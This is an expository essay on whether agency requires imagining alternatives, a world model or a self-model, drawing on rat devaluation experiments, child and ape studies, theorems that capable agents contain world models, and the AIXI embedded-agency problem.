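Under model-free control, the rat goes back to the lever because the stored value of pressing it (0.8) is still higher than that of pulling the chain (0.5). The illness has not changed the value of pressing because the rat was not pressing the lever when it fell ill. Under model-based control, the rat predicts that the lever will bring sucrose, gives sucrose its current value of zero, and pulls the chain.

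The model-free rat will eventually catch up. In a common learning rule, each press moves the stored value *V* a fraction α of the way towards the reward *r* that the rat has just received:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

If α is 0.1 and sucrose is now worth nothing, each press multiplies the lever's value by 0.9. After four presses the value is about 0.52, and after five it is about 0.47, so the rat switches to the chain. The two kinds of control therefore produce different behaviour only until the rat has had enough new experience of the lever, and an experimenter has to test the rat before then to tell them apart.

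Both rats pursue food, and both adjust when an action stops producing it. Model-free control also saves the time and effort of prediction, which is an advantage where circumstances rarely change. There is a separate mathematical literature on whether any system that can handle a wide enough range of tasks must contain a predictive model.

### The outcome-devaluation experiments

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the decisive test on rats. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received a second food whatever they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated strictly within each session. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the experimental group developed an aversion to the earned food and the control group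 to the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced no food, a procedure called extinction.

Because the test was run in extinction, with no food delivered, the rats could not learn during it that pressing the lever earned a food they now disliked. Under purely model-free control, unrewarded pressing would lower the lever's stored value, but by the same amount in both groups. Yet the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls in both experiments. Illness in general cannot explain the difference, since the controls had been ill too. Adams and Dickinson also tested the rats with the foods afterwards and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The experimental rats still pressed a little, and Dickinson later suggested that this remaining pressing was habit.

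Later researchers often gave the rats two actions. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design like the worked case above, with a lever and a chain for the actions and pellets and sucrose for the foods. In this design, however, the experimenters devalue one food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. The rats then favour the action that brings the other food.

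Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned these tests into criteria for intentional action in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). By their desire criterion, an animal's behaviour must depend on how much it wants the outcome, which is what devaluation tests. By their belief criterion, it must also depend on a belief that the action produces the outcome. The usual test is contingency degradation, in which an animal that has learned to press a lever for food starts to receive the same food whether it presses or not. It then presses less, although it likes the food as much as before. This is weaker evidence than the devaluation result, because an animal that stored one value for pressing and another for waiting would also press less once it learned that waiting was just as rewarding, without having any causal beliefs.

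Heyes and Dickinson did not think that every animal running towards food would pass their test. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl retreated twice as fast as a chick approached it and came closer when the chick moved away, yet the chicks kept running after it. Heyes and Dickinson argued against one possible explanation, that the chicks were acting reasonably on a stubborn belief, because in arrangements of this kind rewarding an animal for moving away makes it start approaching again. If the animal's belief followed the evidence, the reward would make it less likely to approach.

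Even the rats' desires are less straightforward than the criterion suggests. In a 1992 study by Bernard Balleine, described in *Animal emotion*, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When Balleine later tested some of them hungry, again with the lever delivering no food, they pressed no more than the others. Hunger increased pressing only in rats that had already eaten the food while hungry. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that this food was better when they were hungry. So a model-based rat may also rely on stored values, but it attaches them to outcomes instead of actions.

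Adams and Dickinson's result is good evidence that rats act on a representation of a goal, and so have intentional agency, but not that they compare futures. There was only one lever, so a rat could pass the test by predicting a single outcome, disliking it and leaving the lever alone. Even a correct choice between a lever and a chain need not involve comparison. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) distinguishes accounts in which an animal starts by considering a possible response from accounts in which the thought of a goal calls to mind the action that obtained it before. On the second kind of account, a rat could think of pellets and pull the chain without considering what the lever would bring.

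Researchers also disagree about whether the result shows that rats understand their presses as interventions in Pearl's sense. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) criticise those who count any response that changes with the value of its outcome as an intervention, and therefore as a sign of causal knowledge. They object that this takes for granted what the animal understands about its own action.

Brain recordings are more direct evidence that rats consider options. Hills describes cells in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is in a particular place, and that can replay the patterns of earlier journeys while the animal is awake and about to decide. Adam Johnson and David Redish found in 2007 that as rats chose between two paths in a maze, this activity represented places ahead of them, first along one path and then along the other. So rats seem to represent alternative futures, at least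 one after the other. But the devaluation results don't imply that rats would stop being agents if they couldn't do this.

### Two ways that one event could turn out

A rat at a junction represents the results of two actions it could take. Representing that a single event outside one's control could turn out in either of two ways is a different ability. Redshaw and Suddendorf tested for it in *Children's and Apes' Preparatory Responses to Two Mutually Exclusive Possibilities* (2016). They dropped an item into a forked tube with two openings at the bottom, and let 90 children and eight great apes (chimpanzees and orangutans) try to catch it. Covering both openings ensures a catch. Most of the four-year-olds did this on the first trial, but none of the two-year-olds or apes did. Some apes and two-year-olds covered both openings on later trials, but trial and error could explain this.

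In *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020), Leahy and Carey suggest that a young child can simulate where the item will go but takes the result as fact. Having imagined the item coming out on the left, the child covers the left. On their account, the child lacks a way to mark the imagined outcome as merely possible, so that it can stand beside another that excludes it. They find the same pattern in a task with three cups. An experimenter hides one sticker in a cup that stands alone and another in one of a pair of cups, and the child may open one cup. Only the single cup is certain to hold a sticker. A child who settled on one cup of the pair as the second sticker's location would see two equally good choices and pick the single cup half the time. Three-year-olds do only somewhat better than that.

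A child or an ape may fail the tube task for other reasons. A child may not think of using both hands, and an ape that catches half the food with one hand may see little reason to try harder. Jan Engelmann and his colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about chimpanzees in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities* (2021) and *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023). In the 2023 experiment, a chimpanzee had two pieces of food to defend against a human competitor. Sometimes it could tell which piece the human would try to steal, and sometimes either piece might be the target. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both pieces when either was at risk, which fits the view that they prepared for two possibilities. However, a chimpanzee could also guard each piece because it treats each as threatened, without representing that the human would take one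 *or* the other. Success with the forked tube also has a simpler possible explanation, since a child could learn to cover every hole from which things sometimes fall.

The dispute matters for the psychology of possibility but has little bearing on whether these creatures are agents. Even if Leahy and Carey are right about two-year-olds, a child of that age who drags a chair to the kitchen counter to reach a biscuit is still acting on what she wants and how she thinks she can get it. Representing incompatible possibilities may be functionally necessary for covering both openings at the first attempt, but intentional agency does not depend on it.

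### Tomasello's tiers of agency

In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, Tomasello (2024) treats comparing alternatives as important to agency but not required for its simplest form. He describes three forms of individual agency, each of which adds a tier of control to the one before. A goal-directed agent decides whether or not to do something (a go/no-go decision). An intentional agent can also simulate several possible actions and their likely results, and choose among them. A metacognitive, or rational, agent can also monitor its own thinking and reconsider a decision when it gets new information. Tomasello thinks these forms evolved in the first vertebrates, the first mammals and the first great apes, and he uses lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees as their living models. Humans added shared agency, in which partners or whole groups pursue goals together.

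Tomasello finds the same order in children. Until about nine months, infants make only go/no-go decisions. They begin to choose between represented options at nine to twelve months, and to regulate their own thinking at three or four years. His evidence for the first change includes an error infants make when searching for hidden objects. An eight-month-old will pull away a single cloth to get at a toy. But if there are two cloths and she has found the toy under cloth A, she will often look there again even after watching someone put it under cloth B. Infants search reliably under B only at around eleven months. Six-month-olds tend to reach for whichever of two toy animals has behaved more kindly. This looks like a choice, but Tomasello suggests that they may simply have come to like one animal and reach for it on sight, without comparing it with the other.

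The search error doesn't establish that younger infants represent only one option. An infant could have both places in mind but be unable to hold back a movement that has just succeeded. Success also doesn't prove that an infant compares the two places, since she could reach for B because she last saw the toy there. The proposed order is plausible, but these tasks test it only indirectly.

Tomasello's claim that one-year-olds can represent alternatives is mostly compatible with the forked-tube evidence, which suggests that two-year-olds cannot, if we separate options a child can choose between from outcomes left to chance. A one-year-old could imagine reaching left, then imagine reaching right, and do whichever seemed better, without grasping that a falling ball might go either way.

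Tomasello uses "intentional agency" more narrowly than Sebo does. His definition includes choosing between represented possibilities, so his scheme can't be used to show that intentional agency in Sebo's sense requires such a choice. A lizard that stalks an insect might represent both the insect and the meal and still make only go/no-go decisions.

An animal can make a go/no-go decision by representing only the future in which it acts, even though the decision is arguably a choice between acting and not acting. It could follow the rule "pounce if the expected meal is worth more than 0.3", which takes one prediction and a fixed threshold. The threshold makes sense because waiting has some value too, but evolution or past learning may have set it, so the animal doesn't have to imagine waiting. Intentional agency does require representing something that is not yet the case, since a desire represents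 how things would be if it were satisfied, but the agent need not compare that future with another.

### Counterfactuals as the mark of cognition

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, use counterfactual modelling to distinguish cognition from simpler kinds of flexibility. They describe three imaginary creatures in terms of active inference, a theory on which an organism acts to keep its sensory states close to those it "expects", though the expectations need not be conscious.

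The first creature resembles *E. coli*. It keeps no record of longer trends, so a brief dip in nutrients can make it tumble out of a rich patch. The second has an internal clock and can track slower changes. If cold nights make swimming harder, it comes to slow down each night before the temperature drops. This works well while the pattern lasts, but a sudden move from a European winter to an Australian summer would leave it badly adjusted for a long time.

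The third creature can work out what it would sense if it followed a given policy under different conditions. If strong sunlight might dry up its food, it can compare the results of tumbling in a sunny world and in a shady one. It can also act purely to find out which world it is in. According to Corcoran and colleagues, only this creature has cognition. They would also attribute cognition to real bacteria if experiments showed that the bacteria seek out information to plan where to swim next.

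But they call all three creatures agents, and withhold the word only from something that adjusts its own internal state and never acts on its surroundings. Their proposal therefore doesn't support Moruzzi's and, if anything, counts against it, since two of their three agents cannot imagine alternatives. Their notion of the counterfactual is also broad. It covers both preparing for a puncture on the way to work and wondering how a past decision might have gone better, and preparing for a puncture requires only predictions about interventions. They also admit that cognition may have no sharp lower boundary and may fade gradually into simpler forms of regulation.

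### Habits and skills

Human and animal habits are a harder case for the view that acting requires imagining alternatives. *Investigating habits* reports that devaluing the food reduces lever pressing in animals that have learned the task but have not practised it much further. Thrailkill, Michaud and Bouton explain that after extended practice, goal-directed behaviour can become a habit triggered by stimuli in the environment. A rat with such a habit keeps pressing the lever for food it would refuse to eat.

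Having alternatives during practice seems to slow this change. Klossek and colleagues (2011) trained people to obtain short video clips, showed them one clip until they were tired of it, and then offered them a choice of two actions. Those who had practised with both actions available favoured the one that led to the clip they weren't tired of, while those who had practised each action on its own chose the two equally often. One explanation is that someone who performs the same action at a steady rate stops noticing what happens when they don't perform it, and so loses track of what the action is for. If so, having alternatives helps to keep behaviour goal-directed but isn't part of what acting is.

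Philosophers could deny that habitual pressing is an action. According to Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, the standard view separates mere responses, which associations can explain, from purposive actions, which normally happen only when they fulfil the agent's purpose. On this view, the overtrained rat's pressing is a mere response. Butterfill himself argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, because no single model fits every case. Excluding all habits would certainly be odd. If Gus moves his shop and Larry, thinking about something else, walks to the old address, the walk no longer serves Larry's purpose, but it is still something he does, unlike a nosebleed, which happens to him.

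A more careful version of the requirement is that an agent must be *able* to represent alternatives, but need not do so every time it acts. Larry meets it because he can stop at the empty shop and think about where else to go. People who have the relevant knowledge but don't use it can meet it too. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which participants tilt a vending machine left or right to get different snacks. After correctly answering six questions in a row about which tilt brings which snack, they learn that one snack is now worth less. Some people with psychosis are impaired at shifting towards the more valuable snack. They are plainly agents, and the careful version can count them as agents because they may still be able to consider alternatives in other settings.

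This defence fails for creatures that never had the ability to represent alternative futures. The simple learner that stores one number for each direction never had it, and neither did the first two creatures that Corcoran and colleagues describe. To exclude them, a defender must explain why lacking this ability means that they don't act at all. Moruzzi's appeal to unfamiliar situations explains only why they would act less well.

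Skilled action differs from habit because it stays sensitive to its goal. A tennis player returning a fast serve has no time to picture three possible shots and pick one. Hills notes that tasks such as driving become automatic with practice and then suffer less when a person does something else at the same time. But if an experienced driver hears that the restaurant she is driving to has closed, she turns round, whereas the overtrained rat would have kept going. She takes each bend in order to reach her destination, without weighing up other ways of taking it.

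A defender might answer that the driver's brain compares possible movements too quickly for her to notice. This could be true, and only research on how the brain controls movement can settle it. Perhaps we have to discover the nature of action, as we did the chemical composition of water. But evidence about drivers would show how human brains produce skilled movements. It would not rule out that a system could act by producing equally goal-sensitive movements in another way, such as by having the thought of the goal trigger the right response.

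## Must a capable agent contain a model of its environment?

An agent can pursue a goal without comparing the futures its options would lead to. It might still have to contain a world model, meaning information from which the effects of its actions can be predicted. Several researchers have tried to prove that any agent that performs well must contain one.

The best-known early attempt to prove that a capable agent must contain a model of its environment is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The theorem is much weaker than its title. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, it establishes only that some optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. People call this mapping from states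 to responses a model, but the response may be the same for every state. Suppose that a room stays at a constant temperature whenever its window is shut, whatever the weather. A nail that holds the window shut regulates the temperature perfectly but contains no information about the weather.

### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt consider a harder task than regulation. Their agent has to keep making good decisions after its environment changes, without any chance to relearn. They measure its success by regret, the difference between the average payoff of the best possible policy and that of the agent's own policy:

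δ = E[*U* | best policy] − E[*U* | agent's policy]

Here *U* is the payoff, and an agent with zero regret is optimal. A distributional shift is a change in the process that produces the agent's observations and payoffs. The theorem covers shifts that alter a variable directly, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or turning every "yes" into a "no". It also covers random mixtures of these changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward whose patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She must judge how much danger each patient is in, and she can't make random decisions first to see what happens.

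They prove that if an agent has zero regret after every such shift, its policy determines a complete causal model of the variables that affect the payoff. The model includes a graph of which variables directly cause which others and the probabilities involved. If the regret is small but not zero, the model is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

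A simplified case shows how an observer can infer an agent's model from its decisions. Suppose a doctor has to classify patients as ill or well without examining them, and earns a point for each correct answer. Her best policy is to answer "ill" whenever more than half of the patients are ill. An experimenter tells her that an accident has infected a random fraction *m* of them, and raises *m* until her answer changes. If she is optimal and switches at *m* = 0.375, the original rate of illness, *q*, must satisfy 0.375 + 0.625*q* = 0.5, so *q* is 0.2. The experimenter can then fix another variable, such as the patients' diet, and repeat the test; if she switches at a different *m*, diet affects the illness.

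The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, which rules out cases like the nail. It also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred, but this strengthens the result, since adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard. The theorem does not hold in a few finely tuned environments, such as one where changing a variable makes the payoff fluctuate more but leaves its average the same.

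The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. This is true of a doctor who only classifies patients, but not of a rat that walks to its food. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

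A causal model of this kind is enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions, the second rung of Pearl's ladder. The theorem doesn't cover the third rung, which concerns what would have happened if things had been different. It also doesn't apply to a mouse that finds the moved cheese by trial and error, because that mouse adapts by relearning.

### Pursuing many goals

An agent might instead stay in one environment and pursue many goals there. In 2025, Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a second theorem, about such agents, in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

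The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

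A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. If its failure rate is δ, then for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. For example, if δ is 0.25 and the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with this failure rate must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

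By the theorem, the policy of any such agent determines an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose that *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the agent need only succeed a tenth as often as the best possible one, the error at depth 10,001 is at most about 0.02. An agent that can handle long enough sequences therefore contains an accurate model even if it fails most of the time. However, the bound is loose for rare events. If *P* is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the error at depth 101 could be nearly five times *P*, so a competent agent may still know little about unlikely outcomes.

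### How to extract the model

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that a stiff door opens with probability 0.3 whenever a robot pushes it, and swings shut afterwards. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Raise the left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times.
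- Raise the right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which arm to raise. An optimal robot raises the arm that commits it to the more likely result.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Arm raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
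| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The experimenter raises *k* from zero, and the robot switches arms at *k* = 3. This switching point is the median number of openings, which is always close to the number of tries multiplied by the probability. The algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of tries, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 1,000 tries, the robot would switch at 300 and the estimate would be 0.2995. Each try adds two sub-goals (pushing the door and getting a particular result), and raising an arm adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21.

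The estimate is less precise when the robot is less reliable. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely result as long as that result is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch anywhere from *k* = 2 to *k* = 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.15 to 0.35.

The experimenter needs only the robot's first action for each goal, so the robot doesn't have to push the door during the test. By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state, the experimenter can recover all the transition probabilities without looking inside the robot or knowing how its designers trained it.

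Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals built from up to 100 tries, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows only that an outsider can recover an existing model. It gives no independent evidence that agents built without one acquire it.

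### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth one. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the transition probabilities, even roughly, from the choices of an agent that is optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next action but may fail at longer goals.

Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. It should push the left door rather than the right one whether their probabilities of opening are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses a more extreme case, in which all the actions in a state have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the probabilities, whatever they are, cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

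A longer goal reveals more because it makes the agent compare different numbers of successes for the same action. If the robot has to decide whether three openings in ten is a lot or a little, its choice must depend on how often the door opens, not just on whether another door opens more often.

### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires the failure rate to be below one half. This limit is needed because a robot could choose its arm by tossing a coin. The probabilities of the two results add up to one, so the coin would give the robot a success rate of one half on every goal in the door test. That is at least half the success rate of the best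 possible robot, yet nobody could learn anything about the door from its choices.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. An experimenter can offer the robot a choice between having the door open once and having it stay shut several times in a row. If the robot prefers three failures in a row to one success, then (1 − *P*)³ ≥ *P*, so *P* is at most about 0.32. If it prefers one success to four failures in a row, *P* is at least about 0.28. The experimenter learns *P* more precisely from these two choices than from the whole series in the table.

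Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the condition differently, requiring only that the agent's average regret over all the test goals be low. The agent may therefore fail badly at some of them. An outsider can still recover approximate probabilities for the effects of the agent's actions, but the guarantee covers only the average error.

Nayebi also proves that even perfect knowledge of these probabilities does not generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, the two feeding machines, each with a lever and a chain, differ only in whether the other option would have worked after one failed. An agent could be optimal at all the test goals without being able to tell these machines apart. The exception is an environment without chance, where knowing what each action does is enough to know what would have happened if the agent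 had taken it.

Knowing the effects of one's actions also leaves some causal questions on the second rung unanswered. Suppose a lamp and a meter always change together. An agent can bring about any combination of their states that its actions allow without knowing which drives the other. It needs to know this only if someone might interfere with one of them, for example by fixing the meter at zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in an environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals within it.

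### What an agent must remember

In the 2024 theorem, the agent knows how its environment has changed. Yamin and colleagues ask what an agent must store if it has to find this out. Their first theorem extends the argument about the machine that must remember whether a light was red or green. Suppose an agent reaches the same state in two environments, and the actions that are good there in one environment are clearly worse in the other. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory on reaching that state must differ, at least statistically, between the two environments.

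The theorem also gives a minimum size for the difference. Suppose that any nearly optimal agent always reaches the shared state, that a wrong action there loses one point, and that the agent's average loss in either environment is at most 0.1. If we ignore any discount on later rewards, the difference between the agent's memories in the two environments must be at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, on a scale where 0 means the memories have the same distribution and 1 means they never overlap.

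Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and another going down. The controls work as labelled in the normal version, while "up" and "down" are reversed in the swapped version. The agent knows which arm to reach but not which version it is in, and it can't leave a mark at the fork to consult later.

An agent that always chose an arm at random when it reached the fork would succeed half the time. The trained agent without memory succeeded only 19 per cent of the time, because it often hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor. An agent with access to its last few steps succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two agents with recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded 75 and 78 per cent of the time. An agent without memory succeeded every time if the experimenters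 told it which version it was in.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit it did no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor reveals the version. After an agent with memory entered an arm and came back, the classifier was right at least 97 per cent of the time, but for the agent without memory it stayed at 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the successful agents stored what the theorem requires, though the test used only a very small world with two versions.

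A second theorem derives a world model from an agent's memory. If the memory is enough to estimate the value of each action for a suitable set of one-step goals, then someone could use it to predict approximately what each action will do next. In ForkWorld, a network trained on the memory of one recurrent agent predicted the next position at the fork with an error rate of 17 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common result.

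The second theorem is less surprising than the first, because it assumes much of what it concludes. The value of each one-step goal is an average over the possible next states, so if enough of these values can be estimated from the agent's memory, that memory already contains the information needed for prediction. The first theorem assumes only good performance, but it proves just that the agent's memory must distinguish the two environments, which requires much less information than a model of either.

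### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan, or that the agent knows anything about its environment.

A robot that follows a lookup table shows why these claims are different. For each goal in the door test, the table lists which arm to raise. The table encodes the door's probability, because the entries change from "right" to "left" at *k* = 3, but the robot only reads the entry and raises the arm. It never predicts what the door will do, and the experimenter calculates the probability from the entries. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, testing every transition with ten tries takes about 20,000 goals. A second table, listing how to get from each state to every other, needs only 400 entries. A robot with these two tables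 would meet the condition that the proof actually relies on, without planning.

This kind of robot becomes impractical if it has to handle every goal of the same depth. Cifuentes's formula gives more than 2<sup>4,200</sup> goals of depth 21 that offer a choice between two sequences. Any agent of realistic size that could handle all of them would need a compact way of working out what to do, and predicting the results of its actions is an obvious way to do that. This is a good practical reason to expect very general agents to use their models, but the theorems leave open how an agent works out its choices.

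Cifuentes gives an even odder case, in which all the states of an environment look the same to the agent. An optimal agent can achieve the test goals by choosing the right first action and then moving at random for as long as it takes. Its first choice still encodes the transition probability, but it can't tell where it is and may achieve its goal without detecting this. It would be strange to say that this agent understands its surroundings. The case depends on the goals having no time limit and being defined by states the agent can't distinguish. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without encoding anything about the transition probability.

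Researchers need other evidence to show that an agent uses a model. The devaluation experiments provide some for rats, since a rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it now dislikes is acting on a prediction that the lever will deliver that food. In artificial systems, including language models, researchers can also alter an internal representation and check whether behaviour changes to match.

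### Broad and narrow competence

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perception and action without an internal model. The theorem refutes Brooks, for environments that meet its assumptions, if he meant that a broadly competent agent need not contain information about what its actions do. It is compatible with his view if he meant that such an agent need not consult an internal model when it acts, as the robot with the lookup tables shows.

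The theorem also doesn't contradict Brooks where an agent has only a few goals. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. The bacterium pursues sugar and avoids some harmful chemicals, and the mouse that stores one number for each direction pursues cheese. Neither has to decide whether three successes in ten are more likely than four, so neither meets the condition.

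The theorems therefore support a claim of functional necessity, that an agent needs a model to perform at a certain level. Unlike most such claims, this one specifies the level, as a range of goals or changes and a limit on failure or regret. The theorems do not support the constitutive claim that something must have a model to be an agent at all. A robot that failed at every goal deeper than two would be a poor general agent, but it could still find its way to a charging point and adjust when someone moved it.

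Even a broadly capable agent may not need the model from the start. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent chooses well from its first action, before it can see how the door behaves. If it could push the door a hundred times before committing to an arm, it could start with only a general method for learning from experience. By the time it chose reliably, its memory would have to reflect how often the door had opened.

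## Does acting over time require a lasting model of oneself?

An agent may be able to predict how its actions will affect its surroundings without representing itself. Whether it needs a self-model depends on what that model has to contain. Some tasks require an agent only to distinguish itself from its environment, while others require some knowledge of its body and abilities. A temporal self-model contains much more, because it represents the agent as the same individual in the past and future. Philosophers disagree about whether acting over time requires one.

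### Telling self from environment

When an animal turns its head, the image in its eyes shifts as it would if the room had turned instead. To tell the two apart, the animal needs some information about its own movement, and a copy of the command to its neck muscles would be enough. Its brain could use the copy to predict the shift, subtract that prediction from the actual shift, and treat any remainder as movement in the world. This calculation does not represent the animal as a thing with a body or a past.

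A bacterium can't even tell itself from its environment, since it responds in the same way whether it has swum to a richer spot or more sugar has drifted towards it. This ability is functionally necessary for ignoring the effects of one's own movement, but if a bacterium is an agent, minimal agency doesn't require it.

People also have a feeling of being a self. *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self* (2021) divides this feeling into a sense of agency (the feeling that I produced an outcome) and a sense of ownership (the feeling that a body part or mental state is mine). Both are unreliable. In the rubber hand illusion, people come to feel that a rubber hand belongs to them. The sense of agency weakens when experimenters make it harder to select an action, even if the outcome is just as predictable. The person has still acted, so an account of agency shouldn't require the feeling.

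### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on a four-legged robot that had to discover how its own parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. It made a random movement, recorded the tilt, and generated 15 candidate models of its body that might explain the reading. It then searched for a movement for which the models' predictions differed as much as possible, because the result would show which models were wrong. After 16 movements, it used its most accurate model to work out a way of walking in simulation, then tried that walk on the floor.

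The robot found the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that chose their movements at random. The researchers then removed part of a leg. Starting from its best earlier model, the robot estimated the length of the remaining part (9.7 centimetres) with an average error of about 2 centimetres, compared with about 5 for the random versions. It used the new model to work out a different gait and could move forward again.

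A robot can also recover by trying out movements without any model of its body, but this can take hundreds or thousands of attempts. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover might damage itself further or fall off a cliff in the process. This is a good reason to give a rover a self-model. But the experiment doesn't show that a robot needs one to recover quickly, because it only compared ways of learning a self-model, and even the two versions that moved at random built one.

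The robot's self-model also covered only its present body. The old model was the starting point for the new one, but the robot did not represent itself as having once had a longer leg. A system can therefore plan with a model of its body and have no model of itself over time.

### A planner that leaves itself out

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world it is trying to understand has to include itself in its model of that world. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. Nothing in the game can alter Alexei's brain, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy is made of the same stuff as everything else in her world, and events there can change how she thinks.

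Alexei's situation resembles that of AIXI, an idealised planner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses its action at step *k* by the formula

*aₖ* = arg max<sub>aₖ</sub> Σ<sub>oₖrₖ</sub> … max<sub>aₘ</sub> Σ<sub>oₘrₘ</sub> [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last step. The final sum covers every computer program *q* that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a program two bits longer than another has a quarter of the weight. The rest of the formula works backwards from step *m*. At each step it averages over what AIXI might observe, on the assumption that AIXI will then take the best action. No real computer could carry out the whole calculation.

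The programs predict observations and rewards, but they take AIXI's actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI treats its policy as fixed and safe from being overwritten by anything in the environment. *Anvil Problem* quotes a well-known complaint by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because it cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

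Yudkowsky's prediction is too confident. AIXI could learn that certain events lead to a long run of zero reward, even if it could not represent why. *The Problem with AIXI* considers training it with small, survivable changes to its hardware, such as sticking a magnet to a fuse so that its right arm slows down. One mistake with an anvil would still be fatal, but that is a problem for anything that learns by trial and error, with or without a self-model. Humans avoid many such mistakes because small injuries hurt, and a designer could give a machine a similar penalty.

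A less dramatic example shows the fault more clearly. Suppose a machine has two buttons. The right one gives one point per turn and the left one gives nothing. Before a game of ten turns, the machine can take a pill that immediately gives it three points but makes it press the left button on every turn. AIXI calculates that it will get 3 + 10 = 13 points with the pill and 10 without, because it assumes that it will go on choosing the better button. It takes the pill and gets three points. When the pill wears off, AIXI may well make the same mistake again, because it has no record of taking the pill, pressing the right button and doing badly.

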